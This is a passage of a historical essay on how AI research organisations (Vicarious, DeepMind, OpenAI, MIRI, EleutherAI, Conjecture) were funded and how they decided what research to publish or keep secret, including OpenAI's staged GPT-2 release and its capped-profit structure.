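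Vicarious made its best-known announcement in October 2013, about CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. Vicarious (2013) claimed that its software could solve modern CAPTCHAs at success rates of "up to 90%", using far less data and computing power than other methods. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken if a program solves even 1 percent of its puzzles. Phoenix said the company did not intend to sell the software. The announcement was partly a recruiting advertisement, since he told Reuters, in an interview that Euro Weekly News (2013) carried, that the company wanted to show it was "the best place in the world to do artificial intelligence research".

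Vicarious offered a video but no paper. George told Scientific American that writing papers would force the team to think one year ahead, although it needed to plan much further ahead than that, and Phoenix added that they did not want to help spammers. A reporter who doubted the claim sent the founders some CAPTCHAs over Skype. The software solved one from PayPal at once but failed on one with Cyrillic letters and another with a chessboard pattern, according to Gizmodo. Three puzzles are too few to estimate a success rate, but the test shows how little evidence outsiders had.

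Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at New York University, called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype". He objected that CAPTCHAs were an easy target compared with recognising objects in photographs, and that a company cannot lose on a test it created itself, because nobody else has tried it. George replied that CAPTCHAs contain many of the difficulties of ordinary vision. He said the software had solved 90 percent of 10,000 CAPTCHAs from Google's reCAPTCHA service, and he posted the images for anyone to download. Others could then try their own programs on the images, but they still could not check Vicarious's software.

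Numenta's supporters followed the argument on the mailing list for its free software. One was glad that the code was open because nobody could accuse Numenta of hiding anything. Jeff (2013), in *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'*, advised the group to "under-promise and over-deliver".

In April 2014, less than six months after Vicarious's announcement, Google publicised a rival result. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a network built at Google to read house numbers. The network also transcribed the hardest reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8 percent accuracy.

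### The 2017 paper

Vicarious waited four years after the announcement to publish its method, partly because CAPTCHAs had still been in wide use, according to ScienceAlert. George and eleven colleagues described the method, which they called a recursive cortical network, in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, published in *Science*. Unlike most image-recognition networks, which learn to go directly from pixels to a label, it contains a model of how images are formed and searches for the combination of objects that best explains a given image.

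The model treats an object's outline separately from its surface, so it can recognise a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour or texture. It builds outlines in layers, from short edges to whole letters, and connections between neighbouring pieces keep the lines continuous. To read a word, it passes messages up and down these layers until it settles on one interpretation. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) gives the example of strokes that look like an "m" in isolation but that the model reads as "un" once it considers the surrounding letters.

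Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reported that the network, using a single model, solved 66.6 percent of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 percent of BotDetect's puzzles, and about 57 percent of those from Yahoo and PayPal. People solved 87.4 percent of the reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science. The software reached 90 percent only when the researchers tuned it to one style of puzzle. The 2013 claim of "up to" 90 percent was therefore defensible, but it left out the much lower rates without that tuning. George and the other researchers also reported that, on a separate test of reading text in photographs, the network did better than deep networks with 300 times less training data.

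Vicarious released a version of the code and the CAPTCHA images, which let outsiders compete on equal terms. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed, 2018) describes a neural network trained on the same 500 reCAPTCHA images and tested on the same 5,000. The network got 12.3 percent of them wrong, compared with 33.4 percent for Vicarious's network and 12.6 percent for people. Its task was also harder, because it had to tell capitals from small letters. Part of the improvement came from stretching and distorting the training images to make more examples, but the network did better than Vicarious's even without this.

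This result greatly weakens the case that reading CAPTCHAs from few examples requires a brain-like design. It does not refute the whole approach, because Vicarious's network could also separate overlapping objects and fill in hidden parts, which Yousef and colleagues did not attempt. George and colleagues argued in 2020 that a single model for many visual tasks might perform worse than specialised ones at first and better later. In neuroscience, *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, published in 2025, still uses the network as a model of the visual cortex.

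### Robots, and a sale at an unknown price

Investors kept backing Vicarious despite the criticism of 2013. According to a news item on its website (2020), Vicarious raised another $40 million in the year after the announcement from Thiel, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the firm Formation 8 and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had just lost DeepMind to Google. Vicarious eventually raised about $250 million from backers who included Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk.

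Vicarious turned to robotics as a route to general AI that customers could help pay for. Its published roadmap began with industrial applications, went on to general-purpose robots and ended with human-level AI. According to its investor DCVC, customers paid for robots as a service, using them to pick, pack and stack goods in warehouses.

Intrinsic, an Alphabet company that makes robotics software, bought Vicarious in April 2022. Phoenix and most of the staff named in the deal went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller team joined DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms, and The American Bazaar still gave no price in 2026. If the price was below $250 million, the investors as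 a group lost money, but outsiders cannot compare this sale with DeepMind's without the figure.

### Whether they had to sell

Hodson wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind, because the company had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The games plan is the weaker reason. Hassabis's earlier game studio had closed in 2005 after several disappointing releases, and even GoodAI, backed by a very successful game, employed only about 30 researchers at its height.

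DeepMind's later spending gives an idea of what staying independent would have cost. It spent £200 million on staff in 2017, and a Times Magazine profile from around that time reported that it had 700 people, which makes nearly £290,000 each. At that rate, a team of 50 would have cost about £14 million a year, and the whole $50 million would have lasted a little over two years. Pay was probably lower in 2013, in which case the money would have lasted longer. DeepMind could have carried on for a while as a small company and used the Atari result to ask investors for more.

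DeepMind could hardly have grown as much on its own as it did under Google. It lost £282 million in 2017, more than Vicarious raised from some of the richest people in the world in all its years as an independent company. Hassabis needed a buyer to work on that scale, at least given the funding then available to companies without a product. This doesn't show that the research required that scale, because DeepMind grew that large only after Google had agreed to pay.

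The claim is harder to test for Vicarious, because its cash position and losses in 2022 are not public. Venture money had supported its research for a decade, so until then it could pay for the work without being sold. A smaller research group might have continued, as Numenta's did, but Numenta's founders had supplied much of its money themselves. Vicarious had shareholders who had been waiting since 2012 for a return, and by 2022 it also had a robotics business that another company could buy.

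## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019, and its promise of openness

Google's purchase of DeepMind was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Many such messages became public after Musk sued OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers them. Each side chose which emails to release for its own reasons, so the record has gaps, but it is much fuller than the record for DeepMind or Vicarious.

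OpenAI had no for-profit arm until 2019, so for most of this period it was not strictly a small AGI company, but it competed with such companies, and with Google, for the same few researchers.

### A billion dollars promised

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI announced in its launch post, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), that its backers had committed $1 billion. The backers included Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

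The figure was Musk's idea. Altman and Greg Brockman, former technology chief of the payments company Stripe, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman they needed a much bigger number to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

About 13 percent of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI arrived. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives Musk's share as $38 million. Tax figures collected by Civic Intelligence show a similar total of about $129 million in revenue over four years, with $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $50 million in 2018 and $31.9 million in 2019. The total was still more than Altman and Brockman had first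 hoped for, and more than twice what DeepMind had reportedly raised before its sale.

Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures, awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership that gave it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

Relying on a few donors made OpenAI's budget fragile. Musk suspended his quarterly payments in 2017 during a dispute over control of OpenAI, and Hoffman covered salaries. Altman testified in 2026 that this had left "an extremely short runway of cash", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got half of it. Pledged money could also be slow to arrive. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, part of a tax filing, records $20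 million that a donor promised in 2017 and paid in 2018.

At the end of 2018 the non-profit had assets of $25.9 million and debts of $23.8 million, after spending $51.5 million that year. At that rate the assets would have lasted six months, but Altman told Musk in December that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He must have been counting money from outside the non-profit's accounts, probably the investment round that OpenAI announced the following March.

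### Recruiting against higher offers

Brockman did much of the early recruiting. He asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for the names of the field's best researchers, and invited ten candidates to a day at a vineyard in the Napa Valley, as Cade Metz reported in *Wired* in 2016. Most of them joined. The best-known recruit was Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become research director and much later founded Safe Superintelligence, which publishes almost nothing.

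As a non-profit, OpenAI could not offer its staff shares, so its first offer letters combined a salary of $175,000 with a small interest in each batch of start-ups that Y Combinator funded. Altman liked this because the researchers could get rich without their reward depending on what they built. Musk thought it made their incentives less clear and preferred a cash bonus, which people could exchange for Y Combinator or SpaceX stock.

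On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers. The new salary was still far below the market. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes a February 2016 email in which Brockman listed competitors' pay and offers. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, more than four times OpenAI's salary. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI badly wanted to hire, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Zaremba told *Wired* that the size of his offers put him off because they seemed meant to stop OpenAI as much as to hire him.

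OpenAI asked some recruits to sacrifice more than others. Brockman planned to offer Goodfellow the founders' package and wondered whether to hold firm. Musk replied, "Let's go higher." OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid Goodfellow more than $800,000 for about ten months after he joined, Sutskever more than $1.9 million, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel $425,000 for about half a year. These sums, which include signing bonuses, made up more than a quarter of the $11.2 million OpenAI spent that year. Sutskever said he had turned down several times as much elsewhere, so even he probably took a pay cut.

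Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman were still exchanging drafts with a warning to recruits that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, that clause was replaced with "the work is difficult".

The shared mission attracted people more reliably than it kept them. By January 2018 Goodfellow was back at Google and Andrej Karpathy, another founding researcher, was running AI at Musk's car company, Tesla. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay.

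### Small teams and big experiments

At first OpenAI spread its roughly 40 people over many ideas. Its technical goals of June 2016 included a household robot, an agent that understood language, and a single agent that could play many different games. Alec Radford, who later led the first work on GPT, told Steven Levy of *Wired* in 2023 that joining had been a bit like entering a graduate programme. Small groups suited Sutskever's view at the time. In February 2016 he wrote to Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role".

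Sixteen months later Sutskever had changed his mind, largely because of Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. He explained why in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that a large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at the same time, so a university lab with fewer machines could still compete. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, which could then be a hundred times bigger than one machine could run in the same time. He now attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly.

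OpenAI reorganised around this belief and put more people and machines into a few showpiece projects. A bot beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota in August 2017. Its successor for the full game, OpenAI Five, trained on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Another team taught a robot hand to manipulate objects. By March 2019 OpenAI had around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy.

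The most important result of these years began on a much smaller scale. In 2017 Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors. They found that one of its units had learned, without being taught, to track whether a review was positive. The first GPT model, in 2018, took a month on eight processors. If OpenAI had put everyone on Dota, it might have missed language models. Later models did need scale, however, and GPT-2 had about 13 times as many weights as the first GPT. Dario Amodei, the research director by 2020, told Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* that the lab's research was like an investor's portfolio of bets, a comparison that fits its success with language models.

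### What OpenAI promised to publish

The launch post is the usual evidence that OpenAI promised to be open. In it, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work "as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. This was generous, but it did not oblige OpenAI to release everything. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the post the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

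The founders had discussed limits on openness even earlier. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and suggested that researchers' contracts refer to it. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

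On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded an email from someone who thought this openness was dangerous. The writer cited an essay on the blog *Slate Star Codex*, which argued that publishing everything would help the least careful developer if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one. Sutskever accepted the argument and replied that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup."

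Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its 2024 post but stopped just before this remark. By this reasoning, openness was partly a way to hire people who wanted to publish, and it would become less useful as the lab grew. The plan was not entirely private, since in March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker explaining that OpenAI would give its research away for now but might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology.

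By January 2018, OpenAI's practice had drifted from its launch post. Brockman wrote to Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing", to explain why OpenAI did not measure itself by how many papers conferences accepted. He gave no safety reason. This was a change of emphasis more than a turn to secrecy, since OpenAI preferred working demonstrations and was still releasing code and blog posts.

In the same exchange, Karpathy, by then at Tesla, gave a competitive reason for secrecy. He wrote that if OpenAI could not match Google's spending but kept doing its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

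In April 2018 OpenAI formally stated its intention to publish less in its Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Musk had seen a draft and replied that it "sounds fine". Clark (2018) included the Charter in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, so anyone who followed OpenAI closely could have known that it expected to publish less.

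### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI first held back a major model on safety grounds ten months later. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and released a paper and the smallest of four versions. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

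| 2019 | Weights released | Who could have them |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Everyone |
| May | 355 million | Everyone; selected research partners could also study the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Everyone |
| November | 1.5 billion | Everyone |

In the announcement, OpenAI worried that people could use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing, called the decision an experiment, and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. A staged release would give OpenAI and others time to study each version and build tools for detecting machine-written text before the next one came out.

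Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity at the expense of academics, who could not check a model they did not have. Hugh Zhang argued in *The Gradient*, an AI magazine, that the public would adapt to fake text much as it had adapted to altered photographs, and that releasing the model would speed this up. Another objection was that, because OpenAI had published its method, a malicious group with enough money could reproduce the model, while honest researchers who could not afford to do so had to wait.

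This last criticism was the most accurate. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some chose not to release their models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he would release a copy, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. But withholding a model works only if every group that can build one does the same, and Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs just six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

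In August and November, OpenAI reported what it had learned. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. On a ten-point scale of credibility, readers gave the full model's text 6.91 and the next largest model's 6.72, and this small gap counted in favour of releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on by itself.

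OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because convincing fake text is hard to notice and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The delay led to studies of misuse and detection before the full model was out, but it also kept most academics from examining the model for nine months.

### The capped-profit company

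The shift to big experiments had made donations look inadequate. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million for running it over the next year. A good year's donations could cover that, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought AGI would eventually need up to $10 billion worth of hardware.

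Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to set up a for-profit company, then fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and initially control the board. Sutskever and Brockman told him in September that this would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks within minutes. OpenAI then considered raising money by selling a digital currency, but the plan worried its safety staff and Musk refused to support it. He left the board in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla.

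In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company in which investors and employees could hold stakes but which the non-profit's board controlled. Only a minority of the board could have a financial interest, and members who had one could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also limited what each investor could earn. For an investor who put in an amount *I* with a cap of *c* times the investment, and whose stake would otherwise have paid out *V*:

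*investor receives the smaller of V and c × I; the non-profit receives the rest*

For investors in the first round, *c* was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. That investor would keep all of a $600 million return, but only $1 billion of a $5 billion return, with the other $4 billion going to the non-profit.

A cap this high matters only if the company is extraordinarily successful. DeepMind's early investors reportedly made about 50 times their money, and under OpenAI's rule they would have kept all of it. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times investors' money. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI defended the cap by saying that AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe to investors and staff. If so, nearly all the gains would go to the non-profit, but if OpenAI became just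 a very profitable company, investors would do about as well as in any other start-up.

Hoffman and the venture firm Khosla Ventures led the first round. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, nearly eight times the total donations from the previous four years, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. By 2024 Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion, according to The Fletcher School. In 2016, before the for-profit company existed, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if it would help promote Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft withdrew that condition after Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous". By 2019 OpenAI needed far more computing power and was in a weaker position to refuse conditions.

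OpenAI's work moved out of the non-profit along with its funding. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings reported by Fortune (2026).

### Profit or safety

Musk's 2024 lawsuit presented all this as a betrayal. He alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (The Irish Times, *OpenAI fires back at Musk allegations with trove of emails*, 2024). His main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without describing its internal design. His complaint attributed this secrecy to commercial motives. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, quoted the complaint in a letter questioning OpenAI's non-profit status. OpenAI responded to Musk that its mission had never required it to open-source AGI, and that he knew this.

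The documents support OpenAI on what the founders intended. The founders were discussing limits on release six months before the launch, and Musk agreed in writing to share less of the science two years before he left the board. Profit alone also doesn't explain the history of GPT-2 well. OpenAI withheld the model before it announced its for-profit company, and released it in full after Microsoft had invested. However, others had built similar models by November, so OpenAI gave up little by releasing it.

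The documents do not show that safety was the only reason. Sutskever valued openness partly because it attracted staff, and Karpathy's warning about helping Google had nothing to do with misuse. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training data and methods. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason counted, because either would have led OpenAI to withhold the same details.

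In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, which the non-profit still controls; the non-profit owned 26 percent at the time and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would take the case to the federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

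## MIRI, EleutherAI, Conjecture and Ai2, which chose different rules on disclosure

Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate in OpenAI's case, so organisations without investors are a useful comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded non-profit in Berkeley, California, had nothing to sell, yet in 2018 it decided to keep most of its research private. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on a chat server, worked almost entirely in public. Some of its volunteers then founded Conjecture, a London company with investors and a written secrecy policy. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in Seattle, is a much larger non-profit that releases nearly everything another lab would need to rebuild its language models.

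### MIRI makes secrecy the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong. According to a later MIRI strategy update, from about 2003 the institute worked instead on what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it ran the conference where Demis Hassabis went looking for Peter Thiel.

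For years MIRI published its mathematical work. Its best-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research that relied more on programming. It wanted to find a new basis for AI, one that people could understand and direct from the start, to replace the trial-and-error adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn.

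In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018). Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release would bring a specific safety benefit. This policy went well beyond OpenAI's Charter, which seven months earlier had only predicted that OpenAI would publish less.

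Soares's main safety argument was that nobody could tell in advance what an insight about alignment might lead to. He argued that if MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed, which makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster. The ideas might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Publishing them might then help other developers build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

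He also thought outsiders would lose little. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's current work was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes. Readers of its papers often misunderstood why MIRI had done the work, and explaining it took time he wanted to spend on research. He noted that many start-up founders had found it easier to concentrate when working in secret and without venture capital.

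These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. A group that only wants to save time can publish its notes when the project ends, or leave them in a public folder without explaining them. Only the fear of helping other developers justifies keeping old results private for years. Soares foresaw "potentially very long delays", because it can take a long time to see where an idea leads.

### Inside the institute

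MIRI had already tried secrecy on a small scale, in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone understood that sharing any idea outside would require a long and irritating approval process. Soares reported that researchers, himself included, had been avoiding some ideas because they had not worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. In the closed rooms, they felt able to think first and worry about publication later, and they considered a wider range of ideas.

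The evidence that secrecy helped was what the researchers said about their own thinking. Two years later MIRI observed that small research retreats often seemed to produce unusually good conversations, presumably in part because they were novel and short. Some of the benefit Soares attributed to secrecy may therefore have come from going away together.

Secrecy also applied between colleagues. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 recalled that staff were told not to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to tell an executive about their projects instead, and the executive could connect people doing similar work. This is one person's account of the period before the announced policy. If it is accurate, the arrangement had a weakness, because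 the executive had to spot every useful connection between projects that the researchers could not discuss directly.

### MIRI gives up on the research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private work he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had done it badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research and others were exploring something else.

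This was unusually frank for an organisation that depends on donations. But the update gave no technical details, so other researchers could not help work out which of the three explanations was right, or avoid repeating the attempt. Openness might not have saved the project, however. Few outsiders had engaged closely with MIRI's published work, and some of those who had doubted its approach but could not show that it would fail.

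MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 its researchers released Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. MIRI cautioned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

After ChatGPT appeared, MIRI changed direction again. In its strategy update, MIRI said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The organization would now put policy and public communication first, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that solid technical evidence would sway government advisers and AI developers more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

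By late 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller that September. A second team was drafting an international agreement and studying how governments could monitor AI chips. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. Most of what MIRI now produces is useful only if people read it, so its 2018 policy affects a much smaller share of its work.

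### EleutherAI does its research on a public server

In July 2020 Connor Leahy, who had earlier withheld his copy of GPT-2, helped start EleutherAI. The group aimed to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The founders wanted anyone to be able to use and study such a system, so that its dangers would not be hidden inside a company. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022).

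The whole organisation was a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. All discussions, including those about failed experiments, were open to everyone on the server, except in a few channels for administrators. This was rare even among groups known for openness. BigScience, which built another large public model, organised its work on an invitation-only chat service, and LAION, known for its image datasets, did much of its research on a second, private server.

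Nobody assigned the work. A member with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then described them on the server and looked for volunteers. Once the project was well defined, its members could ask for a share of EleutherAI's donated computing power and get their own channel. People outside the project could read that channel and offer help when they recognised a problem.

EleutherAI's computing power came mainly from companies that rent it out. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of its AI chips, supported the early models, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the graphics processors for the largest one. Lambda Labs, Stability AI and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, also helped. With this help the volunteers released a training dataset and a series of models, which EleutherAI continued after it began hiring staff.

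| Release | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a training dataset | December 2020 | about 800 gigabytes of text |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion weights |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion weights |
| Pythia, a family of models | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion weights |
| Common Pile, a training dataset | June 2025 | 8 terabytes of text |

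Phang and colleagues noted that GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest English language model available to the public when it came out. But it was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, so EleutherAI did not reach its original goal. EleutherAI's tools may have mattered more than its models. Other developers trained on the Pile, and many still use EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that compares language models by running the same tests on them.

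In March 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute with paid staff, led by Stella Biderman. Its backers included Stability AI, Lambda Labs, Friedman, the design company Canva and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. By then other groups were releasing larger models, and EleutherAI turned to studying how models learn. For each of its Pythia models, EleutherAI published 154 snapshots from different points in training and the exact order of the training text. Researchers can use these to find when a model learned a fact or began to memorise a passage.

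EleutherAI's work in 2025 addressed two common objections to open models. The Common Pile contains only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. EleutherAI and its partners trained two models on it, and these performed about as well as earlier models of similar size and computing budget trained on unlicensed text. The other project, *Deep Ignorance*, was a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An open lab cannot take back weights it has released, so it has to deal with dangerous knowledge before training. The researchers therefore removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for a model with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting model lacked this knowledge and resisted attempts to teach it through 10,000 steps of further training, although it could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt.

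### Conjecture sorts its projects by secrecy

Leahy and Sid Black, another EleutherAI founder, started Conjecture in early 2022 with the entrepreneur Gabriel Alfour. The company planned to do alignment research and pay for part of it by selling products. Its first investors included Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrej Karpathy, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed later that year. Friedman was also supporting EleutherAI.

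In July 2022 Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, and Conjecture was mainly worried about discoveries that would bring AGI sooner. Yudkowsky of MIRI and Leo Gao of EleutherAI were among those who commented on a draft. The policy divided projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. Private projects were open to a defined group, usually the whole company, and staff could discuss public ones with anyone.

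Each project's leader set its level together with an infohazard coordinator. Private and secret projects also needed a document listing who knew about them. The published policy was much clearer about this procedure than about what counts as dangerous. It listed a few kinds of information that staff should presume to be hazardous and left other cases to the leader and the coordinator.

Conjecture used a group of 30 people to illustrate how quickly a secret becomes harder to keep. If each person independently keeps it with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* of them do is:

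*P(no leak) = pⁿ*

With *p* at 99 percent, the chance is about 96 percent for four people but only 74 percent for 30. Assuming independence is generous, because colleagues gossip with each other. The calculation favours small groups, but Conjecture also argued for sharing ideas inside the company, where colleagues could criticise and combine them. The private level was a compromise that let the whole staff collaborate on most work. Secret projects gave up some of that help to limit possible leaks.

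Conjecture's rules were more flexible than MIRI's because they allowed a separate decision about each project. They were also incompatible with EleutherAI's way of working. With more computing power, EleutherAI could have run larger experiments, but everyone on the server could have watched them.

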